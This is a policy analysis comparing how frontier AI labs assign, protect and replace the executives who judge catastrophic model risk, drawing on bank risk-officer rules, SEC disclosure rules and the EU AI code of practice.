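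Giving the RSO a formal vote also creates a conflict of interest. Kaplan approves development and release plans, then assesses the risks of the resulting models a few months later. If he found in December that a September release had been a mistake, he would have to report his own error. To avoid this kind of conflict, some banks let a CRO veto loans but not approve them.

There doesn't seem to be a public example of an RSO stopping something the CEO wanted. The most prominent recent pause came from Amodei. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that he had announced a halt to the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Kaplan may have pressed for it, but outsiders can't tell because the two have no public record of disagreeing.

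### The case for and against a founder

As a founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, Kaplan has stature that few CROs can match. Some bankers dismiss their risk managers as a cost centre, but Kaplan's colleagues would find it hard to dismiss him that way. He understands the research, so a team that wants its model released can't easily mislead him with technical arguments. He would also be hard to intimidate, and his resignation would embarrass the company far more than an ordinary manager's.

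Under the model by Landier and colleagues, a founder with a large fortune and a top job has little reason to approve a release to advance his career. But a founder who owns shares gains when a risky release succeeds, and the release might also vindicate his research. Kaplan could be sincere and still find the evidence for releasing a model a little more convincing than a disinterested person would.

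Loyalty could also affect whether Kaplan opposes the CEO. A CRO who does so risks losing their job, while Kaplan would be opposing someone with whom he founded the company and shares control of it. Some founders argue with each other more freely than an employee would, but others have spent years learning to trust each other's judgement, which makes them weak checks on each other.

On balance, Anthropic has a strong safety lead, but the post itself is weakly protected. Suppose that in 2028 Kaplan hands the job to Tomas, an experienced risk manager from outside the company. He inherits the six duties and the right to withhold approval, but he has no vote in the founders' company and no long friendship with the directors. Amodei might well set his pay. The first time Tomas refuses to approve a major release, he will need direct access to the board and a right to meet its independent members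 alone. Kaplan could probably manage without those protections, but the RSP doesn't provide them for his successors.

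## How do Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft arrange it?

Meta and Microsoft have disclosed who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model, but Google DeepMind and xAI have not. At Meta, the decision rests with the Chief AI Officer, who also runs the lab that builds the models. At Microsoft, senior executives or their delegates decide. All four labs belong to larger companies, which can give them ready-made board committees and internal auditors but also puts more managers between a safety lead and the directors. None of the four safety frameworks gives a safety lead the right to meet directors alone, or requires directors to approve the lead's dismissal.

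### At Meta, the head of the lab approves

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The company published the current version on 8 April 2026, according to its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The Director of Alignment and Risk, whom the framework doesn't name, is responsible for the risk assessments, the safety reports that accompany major releases, and updates to the framework. The Chief AI Officer supervises the Director, oversees the whole process and approves deployment.

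In April the Chief AI Officer was Alexandr Wang, who had joined in June 2025. He leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Meta's *Alexandr Wang*. The Director therefore works for the person whose models the Director judges. At the large national banks that follow the OCC's guidelines, no executive from a front line unit may oversee the risk managers.

Meta approves a model in three steps. First, staff test it before adding safeguards, and the two officers rate its risk as moderate or lower, high, or critical. If they rate the risk high, Meta can release the model only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Next, research or product teams review the risk that remains, with reviewers from other disciplines if needed. Finally, someone approves the model, asks for more testing or demands better safeguards.

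Meta's framework is inconsistent about who decides whether to release a model. In one part, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director can decide, while in another, deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. The difference matters only when the Director wants to release a model and the Chief AI Officer doesn't, because under either version the Chief AI Officer can go ahead over the Director's objection.

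The Director may have more influence over the initial rating, because both officers assign it. But the framework has no procedure for settling a disagreement between them, and one officer reports to the other.

Meta's cyberattack tests include a threshold similar to a bank's risk limit, which the Director can cite in a disagreement with the head of the lab. Testers give the model simple hacking puzzles and allow it ten tries at each. If its success rate reaches 75% in any category of puzzle, Meta provisionally rates the model as high-risk and won't deploy it in that form until testers have tried it on more realistic attacks. Meta also withholds some tests from the teams that train its models, which makes it harder to tune a model to pass them.

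The Chief AI Officer, Wang, must ensure that the Director has enough staff, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art" work. This is a fairly strong promise of resources, but Wang presumably also wants computing power to train models.

Meta is still developing a procedure for reporting breaches of the framework. Employees will be able to report anonymously, and every report will go to Meta's internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director. The Chief AI Officer will therefore receive even reports that he approved a model improperly. Anthropic requires at least one board member to receive complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer.

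Meta says it uses "Lines of Defense", the scheme banks use. It doesn't say which line the Director belongs to, but a risk manager who works for the head of a business would normally be in the first line. The internal governance function looks more like a second line, since it periodically reviews risk management and checks that product teams comply. However, the framework gives that function no say over whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

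### Microsoft's executives, officer and council

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) separates the people who recommend a release from those who approve it. Microsoft rates each model's dangerous abilities from low to critical. If a model rates high or critical, the company must add safeguards until the rating falls to medium or low, and must pause development and deployment if it can't get the rating that low.

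Staff then send the test results and a recommendation to the "Executive Officers" responsible for AI governance, or to their delegates. The recommendation has to show that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executives decide whether to accept it, and must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out everything the model could do. This second duty is valuable because an executive who approves a dangerous model can't simply blame a weak report.

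Microsoft doesn't name these executives in the framework or limit whom they can choose as delegates. The person responsible for building a model could in principle also approve it, as at OpenAI.

Microsoft's closest equivalent to a CRO is probably Natasha Crampton, its Chief Responsible AI Officer. She reviews changes to the framework before Microsoft adopts them, but the framework gives her no stated role in approving individual models. A comparable bank officer would help write the lending rules but might not see the £40 million loan. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI defines "restricted uses", which are subject to specific limits on development or deployment, according to the company's entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

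The framework does give some power to people outside the model's development team. Independent internal experts decide whether to bring in outside testers, so the development team can't keep testers out by itself to avoid an embarrassing result.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a further layer, the Responsible AI Council. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI, lead the council. Its other members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and the rest of the business. The framework does not specify whether Smith and Scott are also the executives who approve frontier models.

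The council holds oversight meetings with senior leaders every quarter. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features and supported more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. Most of these reviews had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, but a council that meets four times a year can't examine many of them closely. It can check that the review system works, while other people make most of the decisions.

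### Google DeepMind's unnamed "governance function"

Google DeepMind has published a lot about how it tests for severe risks but very little about who judges the results. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm without extra protection. One level is reached when a model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

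Google DeepMind staff assess a new frontier model before its first external release. If the model has reached a critical level, they develop safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The "appropriate governance function" then decides whether it agrees with the safety case. It can also waive the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small group of trusted testers.

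For models that could speed up AI research or undermine human control, Google DeepMind also requires this approval before some internal uses, such as automating research. This is useful because a model can cause harm inside a company long before customers see it. However, the framework doesn't require the same review of safeguards before the company develops these models further.

The "governance function" could be a council, a committee or one executive. Google DeepMind names no council or officer in its three-sentence governance section. The company says there that it has clearly allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" and has procedures for escalating concerns, but describes neither.

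Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, was the first to include this section. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, welcomed its new thresholds and tighter security but called the governance section thin, with limited accountability to outsiders. The criticism is fair because, although Google DeepMind may well have a good internal system, outsiders cannot check whether the company followed it.

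The missing names matter most when the decision depends on judgement. When Google DeepMind's governance function considers whether people could misuse a model, it may argue that a release adds little risk because other companies' models are already as dangerous. Anthropic may argue the same, but it needs approval from its board and its trust to rely heavily on that argument. Google DeepMind's framework has no such condition.

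Google DeepMind has senior staff with relevant titles, such as Helen King, who was its Vice President, Responsibility, when she introduced a report on Google's AI principles in February 2026 (Richardson and King, 2026, in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*). But the framework gives her no role, so calling her the safety lead or saying whom she would have to persuade would be a guess.

### xAI's risk owners

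SpaceX has owned xAI, the developer of the Grok models, since February 2026. The lab's current framework, xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June and covers four main areas of risk, including weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. An earlier version, xAI (2025), had two broad categories, malicious use and loss of control.

xAI says it assigns "risk owners" to reduce the risks it has identified and to watch for critical incidents. This could be a good system. If one person owns the risk of cyberattacks, colleagues know whom to call at two in the morning when a model starts probing a power company's network. But xAI doesn't name the owners or the posts they hold, and it doesn't say to whom they report. It mentions them only in its section on incidents, so they may have no part in deciding on releases.

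The company promises to proceed with a model only if the model's risks "are determined to be acceptable", but doesn't say who determines this. The framework's governance section is one paragraph about internal structures and legal and compliance reviews. That section names no officer or committee, and the framework doesn't describe how a warning would reach SpaceX's directors.

Before SpaceX filed its share prospectus, former OpenAI staff and several AI safety groups wrote to its prospective investors about xAI. One of the organisers, Page Hedley, told WIRED that xAI had the worst safety practices of the frontier developers "nearly across the board". Hedley was not a neutral source, as he had co-founded a nonprofit that campaigns for better practices. According to AI Directory's summary of the WIRED article, the letter cited reporting that only "two or three" people at xAI were focused on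 safety in January.

| Company | Who assesses severe risk | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Internal staff, with outside experts as needed | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Meta | Director of Alignment and Risk, with the Chief AI Officer | Chief AI Officer; one passage also lets the Director decide |
| xAI | Not stated; unnamed risk owners handle mitigation and monitoring | Not stated |
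| Microsoft | Internal teams, with outside testers where appropriate | Executive Officers or their delegates |

### What a parent company's board adds

A large listed company already has an audit committee and usually has internal auditors, so its lab doesn't have to set them up, whereas a safety lead at a start-up might wait years for the same support. Microsoft's framework, for example, is subject to independent internal audit and board oversight.

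The parent company may also have other sources of income. A six-week delay to a model is expensive for any lab, but Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, still earns money from advertising during the delay. That should make it easier to accept a safety lead's advice to delay, although executives may feel they can't wait if they fear falling behind rivals.

The existing committees help with severe AI risk only if someone assigns it to them. In October 2025 Alphabet's board set up a Risk and Compliance Committee to concentrate on regulatory and operational risks, which the Audit Committee had traditionally overseen (Alphabet (2026)). But in May 2026, investors campaigning to change the Audit Committee's charter argued that no board committee had formal responsibility for AI-related risks (ICCR (2026)). They were concerned mainly with human rights, not catastrophes. A committee with a long agenda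 may neglect a subject that nobody has told it to cover, although Alphabet could reply that a risk committee can examine any risk it chooses.

The charter of Alphabet's new *Risk and Compliance Committee* gives it some promising powers. The committee can meet key managers in executive session, a closed meeting that could let a safety lead speak frankly. It periodically reviews whether Alphabet has enough staff working on risk and compliance. It can recommend, "when necessary or appropriate", that the board approve the appointment of executives who oversee risk. Unlike the Basel principles, that clause doesn't mention dismissals, and the committee can choose not to use it.

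In 2024, one committee of Meta's board was responsible for product compliance, which expressly included "Artificial Intelligence development and implementation" (Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024)). Meta restructured its committees in 2025, and an audit and privacy committee now oversees product compliance, according to Meta (2026). Meta also has a new risk and strategy committee. Its safety framework mentions the board's oversight of compliance but doesn't have the Director of Alignment and Risk report to any committee.

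Under Meta's *Audit & Privacy Committee Charter* (2025), directors review any process for appointing or replacing the company's head of internal audit. This does not give them the right to refuse a change, but a chief executive would at least have to explain it to them. Meta could extend the same rule to the Director of Alignment and Risk by adding a sentence to the charter.

Microsoft's responsible AI leaders regularly speak to the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. The company says this gives directors "visibility into progress" and brings AI into wider discussions of strategy and risk. Regular contact is better than a rule that exists only on paper, but Microsoft describes it as a way to inform directors. Its framework leaves the decision on each release to executives.

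The drawback of a parent company is that a safety lead's warning must pass through more people to reach the parent's risk committee. Suppose that Marta leads safety at a lab owned by a listed company with several other businesses. On 3 March she tells the head of the lab that a new model can help an amateur make a nerve agent. He thinks she is exaggerating, but mentions it to the parent's chief executive, who is dealing with a factory strike that week. The risk committee meets in April, with a privacy fine and a lawsuit already on its agenda. If Marta's warning reaches the committee at all, it may be one line in a forty-page report, and the lab may already have released the model.

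Banks have had this problem for longer, since a large banking group may own dozens of subsidiaries. For foreign banks, the Federal Reserve's answer is a reporting line from the US CRO to the global CRO, so that risk managers can pass a warning up even if the head of the US business dislikes it.

None of the four companies describes an equivalent reporting line in its safety framework. Microsoft comes closest, because Crampton's job covers AI across the whole company, but its framework doesn't require anyone on the model-building teams to report to her. At Meta, the simplest version would be for the Director of Alignment and Risk to report to a risk officer outside Superintelligence Labs, who would report to the risk and strategy committee. The Director could still work with Wang every day.

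### A council or a named officer?

A chief executive can dismiss a safety lead more easily than abolish a council of vice presidents, because abolishing the council would annoy much of senior management. A council can also include people who understand biology, security and law, and one officer is unlikely to understand all three.

But a chief executive can change a council's decisions without abolishing it. If seven members vote four to three against a release, replacing one of the four is enough to reverse the result next time. Outsiders might notice the replacement if they knew the members' names, but OpenAI hasn't published the membership of its Safety Advisory Group. If Google DeepMind's "governance function" is a council, a member could be replaced there too without anyone outside finding out.

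The vice presidents on Microsoft's council include people who run engineering and sales, so many of them would belong to the first line of defence in a bank. They have the authority to make their own staff follow the rules, which a separate safety team might lack. But they also have products to ship, and a member who objects to a colleague's launch may later need that colleague's support.

A council's other weakness is that no one person is accountable for its decisions. If a model approved by four votes to three later helps someone attack a hospital, each of the four can say that the experts seemed confident or that the group made the decision. The UK's Senior Managers Regime avoids this problem in banks by holding named people personally responsible, which a regulator can't easily do with a council.

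Meta's arrangement is much better on this point. If it releases a model that its own tests had shown to be dangerous, it will be clear that the Chief AI Officer was responsible. A named officer can also resign, which outsiders would take as a sign that something may be wrong, whereas few people would notice one member leaving a council. But Wang still isn't independent, because he would have had a strong interest in the decision from the start.

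Companies could combine a council with a named safety lead, much as some banks do when they give the CRO a veto over loans. The council could hear the evidence and vote, while the safety lead, who would sit outside the research division, could hold a release until a board committee had heard both sides. The council would supply the expertise, and the safety lead would have to explain to the directors each decision to use or not use the veto. Microsoft already has a council, a named officer and a board committee that hears from its responsible AI leaders, but its framework doesn't give Crampton the power to hold a release.

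## What happens when a lab's safety lead is removed or leaves?

Under the rules the six frontier AI companies have published, including their safety frameworks, a company can replace its safety lead without getting its directors' approval or telling the public. OpenAI's top safety jobs have changed hands repeatedly since July 2024, and outsiders mostly found out from journalists, a leaked memo or LinkedIn.

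### What the safety frameworks cover

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mentions a "safety organization leader" who works with the company's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), but doesn't specify who chooses that leader or who can remove them. The nearest thing to an appointment rule lets OpenAI's leadership pick the SAG's members, who have a different role.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework names two safety posts, the head of safety systems and the head of preparedness, and lets both propose changes to the document. OpenAI must present material changes in the text, such as a revised definition of cyber risk, to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the directors who can halt a release. It has no duty to tell them when it changes who holds either post, so they might not learn of a new head of safety before the public does.

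In a 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to "maintaining the position of Responsible Scaling Officer". That commitment doesn't protect the person who holds the position, and the current version doesn't appear to add a rule on appointing or removing the officer. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust can reject a professor whom Anthropic picks to comment on a single Risk Report, but no published rule gives them a say over the officer who approves all the reports.

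The other four labs have no removal clause either, and Google DeepMind and xAI don't even identify a safety lead for one to protect.

A lab could still have an unwritten custom, such as the chief executive calling the chair of the safety committee before replacing the safety lead. But the chief executive could skip the call when it mattered, and nobody outside the lab would know.

### Three heads of preparedness

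OpenAI set up its preparedness team in late 2023 under Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In July 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had reassigned him. The company had told staff that he would take a "bigger role within the research organization", working on AI reasoning. A person who saw the announcement thought the new job looked much less prominent, and the site called the move a removal in its headline.

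OpenAI did not publicly announce Mądry's reassignment, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI. A former senior employee told the newsletter that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. This is one anonymous opinion, but Mądry had also been an original member of the SSC, which OpenAI created two months before it moved him. The directors on that committee almost certainly knew about the reassignment, but it is not known whether they had any say in it.

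Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over and held the role for about eight months. In April 2025 he wrote on LinkedIn that he had become an "intern" on a team building healthcare applications three weeks earlier. A spokesperson told Obsolete that he was now "focusing on different areas within the company that he's really excited about". His cheerful post suggests that he chose the move. OpenAI published its new Preparedness Framework the day after his post, which would have been a natural time to tell the public who was now in charge of it.

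OpenAI doesn't appear to have named another head of preparedness for about ten months. That is longer than the eight months Silicon Valley Bank went without a CRO, although OpenAI had a head of safety systems throughout. Chief executive Sam Altman advertised the vacancy on X on 27 December 2025 and warned applicants that it would be "a stressful job". Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*, gave the pay as $555,000 a year plus equity. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025), the new head would lead and carry out the technical strategy for the framework.

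Rogelberg described Mądry as the previous head and didn't mention Quiñonero Candela. This mistake is easy to make when a company replaces people in such roles without announcing it.

The job went to Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February 2026. Altman again discussed the job on X. In July, Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness, even though its head of safety systems was leaving. By the end of that month, Scandinaro had moved to a narrower job studying AI that improves itself, after about five months as head of preparedness, according to The Next Web. The public learned of the move in August from the Financial Times.

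None of the three men seems to have run preparedness for a full year, and each moved to another job inside OpenAI. A rule that covered only firing would not have applied to any of them. The Basel clause also requires directors to approve "other changes" to a CRO's position, so it covers such moves. There is no public sign that OpenAI's directors voted on any of these moves or on Scandinaro's appointment.

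### Did OpenAI disband the team?

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team, which OpenAI denied. Scandinaro's move became part of the dispute. The Next Web, which had repeated the report, added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. It also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn the story.

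According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, explained dividing up the team's work by saying that more capable technology needed "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would integrate safety and security more deeply with research and model development. His explanation is compatible with the denial if the team survived the restructuring in some form.

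OpenAI may not have had much of a preparedness team to disband. In April 2025, after Quiñonero Candela moved, a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams shared the preparedness work. OpenAI apparently spread the work across teams, hired someone to lead it, and then spread it out again fifteen months after the first time. Whether the team was "disbanded" matters less than the fact that no one below Saachi Jain, the head of safety, now seems to be responsible for all of this work.

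That could be a good arrangement. Specialists who work alongside the engineers may spot a problem earlier, and a central team's warnings are easy to ignore. OpenAI slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra in early August, after the change, so the new structure didn't prevent it from acting on a serious warning.

The drawback of dividing the work this way is that each specialist may see only part of a problem. Suppose a new model is fairly good at both planning laboratory work and breaking into computers. The biology lead and the cybersecurity lead might each find the result tolerable. Someone who read both reports might worry about a user who steals a pathogen's design from a laboratory's server and then asks for help growing it. Jain could still make that connection, but she has a much larger department to run.

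Jan Leike, who led an earlier OpenAI safety team until 2024, told the Financial Times that the company was ignoring safety in favour of shiny products. He had left OpenAI for Anthropic, a direct competitor, and had said much the same when he resigned, so his comment adds little evidence about this change.

Whether OpenAI names a new head of preparedness is one sign to watch. Its Frontier Governance Framework gives that officer a role in proposing amendments, so the document needs correcting if the post no longer exists. OpenAI promises to publish material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days, but it could argue that deleting a job title isn't material.

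### Heidecke's departure under the Basel rule

Johannes Heidecke became OpenAI's head of safety systems in 2024, after Lilian Weng left to co-found another AI company. His own departure became public on 10 July 2026 through *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026), a Wired story based partly on a memo to staff from Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Chen explained the accompanying reorganisation by saying that OpenAI was training and releasing models faster and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He thanked Heidecke in a statement but gave no reason for the departure, and the story includes none from Heidecke.

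It is unclear whether OpenAI's safety head chose to leave or was forced out. PYMNTS's headline, *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), describes his exit as a resignation. In Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), an anonymous source described that summer's exits as a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. The source may have been thinking mainly of commercial executives, whose departures led the story.

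Now suppose that OpenAI were a bank, that Heidecke were its CRO, and that it followed the Basel clause on removal.

| Step | If OpenAI removed him | If he chose to resign | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors approve his departure | Applies | Probably doesn't apply | OpenAI has disclosed no vote |
| Directors approve Jain as interim successor | Applies | Applies | OpenAI has disclosed no vote |
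| Directors approve the post's new reporting line, to the vice president of research and safety | Applies | Applies | OpenAI has disclosed no vote |
| Company announces the departure | Applies | Probably doesn't apply | Wired reported it, with a statement from Chen |
| Company discusses the reasons with its supervisor | Applies | Probably doesn't apply | OpenAI has no supervisor of the kind banks have |

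The new reporting line is the most important step, because directors would have had to vote on it whether or not Heidecke resigned. Before deciding whether to resign, he could have asked to meet them without executives present and told them what he thought of putting safety under a research executive. If the directors had followed the rest of the Basel guidance, they would have refused the change, because a CRO should report directly to the board or its risk committee.

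The members of the SSC, OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a risk committee, may well have discussed Heidecke's exit and may even have approved the new structure, but the company has not disclosed any such discussion or approval.

The public, however, would have gained very little from the Basel clause, which doesn't require a bank to publish its reasons. Wired's readers learned that Heidecke was leaving, who would succeed him and whom she would report to. But leaks don't give directors a vote, and they are unreliable. Quiñonero Candela's move took three weeks to become public, and did so only because he posted about it.

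None of this is evidence that OpenAI punished Heidecke for a warning. Turnover was high throughout the company. Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left in 2026 by mid-August, according to The Next Web. Quiet exits also weren't limited to people who judged catastrophic risks. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in July without a public announcement, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*.

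However, even innocent turnover can weaken oversight. Axios reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired OpenAI's main risk committee, the SAG, in 2025, also left in July. That same month, OpenAI lost its head of safety systems and gave its head of preparedness a different job. A newcomer can read the old test results but may not know which safeguards the company had promised to fix later, or which executive had made the promise.

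### Leaving with an explanation

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 launches during three and a half years at OpenAI, gave a much fuller public account when he left in the autumn. He explained his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

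Robinson blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, which is a good reason to doubt that a removal clause would achieve much. If safety staff have stopped recommending delays because they expect to be overruled, the chief executive has no need to dismiss anyone, and the directors will have no dismissal to vote on. But it is also hard to build a culture of speaking up when everyone has seen that management alone decides who keeps the top safety jobs.

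Explanations that people give after leaving are of limited use. They may hold back to protect former colleagues or their own prospects, and by then they have given up whatever influence they had. According to Obsolete, Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI until October 2024, cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for resigning. His case suggests that some objections become public only if the person is willing to quit.

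### Anthropic's handover in 2024

Anthropic handled its only known change of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) more openly. It announced at the time that Jared Kaplan was succeeding Sam McCandlish, who stayed on as chief technology officer. Anthropic doesn't appear to have disclosed whether its directors voted on the change.

Anthropic's change of Responsible Scaling Officer was an easy case, because one founder handed the role to another as a second job and nobody seems to have objected. It shows that a lab can announce such a change without harming itself, but it isn't evidence of what Anthropic would do if the officer refused to approve a model and the chief executive wanted to replace the officer.

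There doesn't seem to be a comparable public case at the other four labs, but outsiders would have trouble noticing one. Meta's safety framework doesn't name its Director of Alignment and Risk, so the company could replace the Director without changing the document. At xAI, a risk owner could leave without the public ever having known who held the post. Microsoft is the exception, since Natasha Crampton is publicly its Chief Responsible AI Officer and people would probably notice if she no longer held the role.

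### What a listed company must report

US securities law requires companies whose shares trade on an exchange to disclose certain departures, but it does not list safety lead among the posts covered. Under Item 5.02 of Form 8-K, a company must file a public report with the Securities and Exchange Commission, usually within four business days, when its chief executive, president, chief financial officer, chief accounting officer or chief operating officer retires, resigns or loses the post. It must also file when a director or any other "named executive officer" leaves.

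A company's named executive officers are anyone who served as chief executive or finance chief and, normally, the three other highest-paid executive officers in its latest disclosure of executive pay. An executive officer runs a main division or function, or makes policy for the company. A researcher who only does research doesn't count, even on $50 million a year.

Whether Item 5.02 requires a bank to promptly report its CRO's resignation can depend on what the bank pays its other executives. A CRO is usually an executive officer, but often isn't among the three best paid. If a bank pays its heads of trading, lending and wealth management $9 million, $8 million and $7 million, and its CRO $6 million, Item 5.02 doesn't require a filing when the CRO resigns. If the head of wealth management were paid only $5 million, the CRO would be the third best paid, and the bank would have to report a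 Monday resignation by Friday.

The bank could still choose to report the departure under another item of the form. Otherwise, investors may have to wait for an annual document to learn about it. For example, Silicon Valley Bank's parent described its talks with its departing CRO in a proxy statement filed about ten months after she stopped serving.

Safety leads are even less likely to be covered. OpenAI was a private company when Heidecke left in July 2026, so it did not have to file. It has since moved closer to a listing, but if it lists with its present structure, Jain will probably be too junior to count as an executive officer. Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk, who works for the Chief AI Officer, is probably too junior as well.

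Anthropic has had to file these forms since its listing in November. As chief science officer, Kaplan may be an executive officer. If he is, and is also among the best paid, Anthropic would have to report his departure from that job. But he could hand the RSO's duties to someone else and remain chief science officer, as McCandlish remained chief technology officer in 2024. Item 5.02 probably wouldn't require a filing for that, even if the change followed a bitter argument about a model.

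Item 5.02 also does not require a company to explain why an officer left. It requires an explanation only when a director resigns over a disagreement with the company or is removed for cause. The company must then describe the circumstances and publish any letter the director sends about them. If Anthropic's chief executive replaced an RSO for blocking a release and a director resigned in protest, the company would have to tell investors about the director's disagreement within days, but Item 5.02 would not require it to publish the RSO's side.

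## What does AI law require of those who oversee risk at labs?

Neither the European Union nor the three US states with frontier AI laws (California, New York and Illinois) require a lab to have a chief risk officer (CRO), or give directors a vote on removing one. The EU comes closest, with a voluntary code of practice that recommends that a senior executive with no responsibility for research or products monitor severe risks, and gives a CRO as an example. The state laws mostly require labs to publish how they govern themselves, though California also bars them from punishing safety staff for certain warnings.

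### Four jobs in the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as biological attacks or losing control of a model. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the final text of the code's section on severe risks. Commitment 8 requires companies that sign the code to give four jobs to suitable people or bodies.

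| Job | What it involves | Who does it in the code's model arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risks | A board committee, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk management and checking it, including by assessing risks | At least one executive who runs neither, such as a CRO |
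| Assurance | Telling the overseers whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar |

This closely resembles the three lines of defence at a bank. The head of research corresponds to the lender on the property desk, and the monitoring executive to the CRO.

A signatory must assign all four jobs but has some freedom over who gets them. Under the code, a signatory that follows the model arrangement is presumed to have met the rule, while any other must show that its division of duties is clear and suits its structure. The requirement that the monitoring executive "must not also be responsible" for research or product development is only a condition of that presumption, so a lab could combine these roles and try to justify the arrangement.

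### Glaese, Jain and Kaplan under the code

Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, could own risks under the model arrangement. She probably couldn't monitor them, because research is one of the code's two examples of work that disqualifies a person from monitoring. OpenAI might reply that she handles only research that makes models safer, and her title alone isn't enough to decide the question.

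Saachi Jain, the head of safety, has a more suitable title but may be too junior. The code assigns monitoring to a member of the company's executive management, and Jain appears to be three levels below Sam Altman. The person need not be at the very top, since one of the code's examples is a "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework". However, if Jain's staff also train models to behave well, they are arguably doing some of the development work that she is supposed to check.

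Jared Kaplan at Anthropic is senior enough, but he is both chief science officer and Responsible Scaling Officer, so he would fail the same condition that Glaese probably fails. Either company may have given the monitoring job to someone else, such as a compliance executive, without announcing it.

Even an executive who met every condition would have much less protection than a CRO under the Basel principles. The code doesn't specify whom the monitoring executive reports to, so the head of research could be their boss. It gives them no right to meet directors and no veto. Only the person who provides assurance, usually an auditor, has a defined route to the overseers, and they may look at a decision months after the company made it.

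The code is better on resources. The company's management bodies must oversee whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Including computing power is sensible because the chips that run safety tests could also train the next model.

On pay and dismissal, the code gives only examples of a "healthy risk culture". One is incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. Another is not firing, demoting or otherwise punishing people who publish information about systemic risks or give it to the authorities, if they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. This second example wouldn't cover a safety lead who was dismissed for privately telling the chief executive to delay a model.

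### Who has signed, and what the EU can enforce

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the rules on responsibility. Meta declined to sign, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). It must still obey the AI Act and show by other means that it does, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Meta therefore never promised to follow the safety chapter's rules on who monitors risk, and its Chief AI Officer both runs the lab and approves its models.

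A company that signs the code can show that it complies with the AI Act by following it, which the Commission says means less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi added that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A lab that signed and then ignored Commitment 8 could lose those advantages. Whether it could be fined is less clear, because the code is voluntary and the binding duties are in the Act. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the extra duties for the most advanced models as testing them, assessing and reducing systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and ensuring cybersecurity. A lab could argue that it can do all of these without a separate risk officer.

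The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, gained its powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and require a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies generally have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

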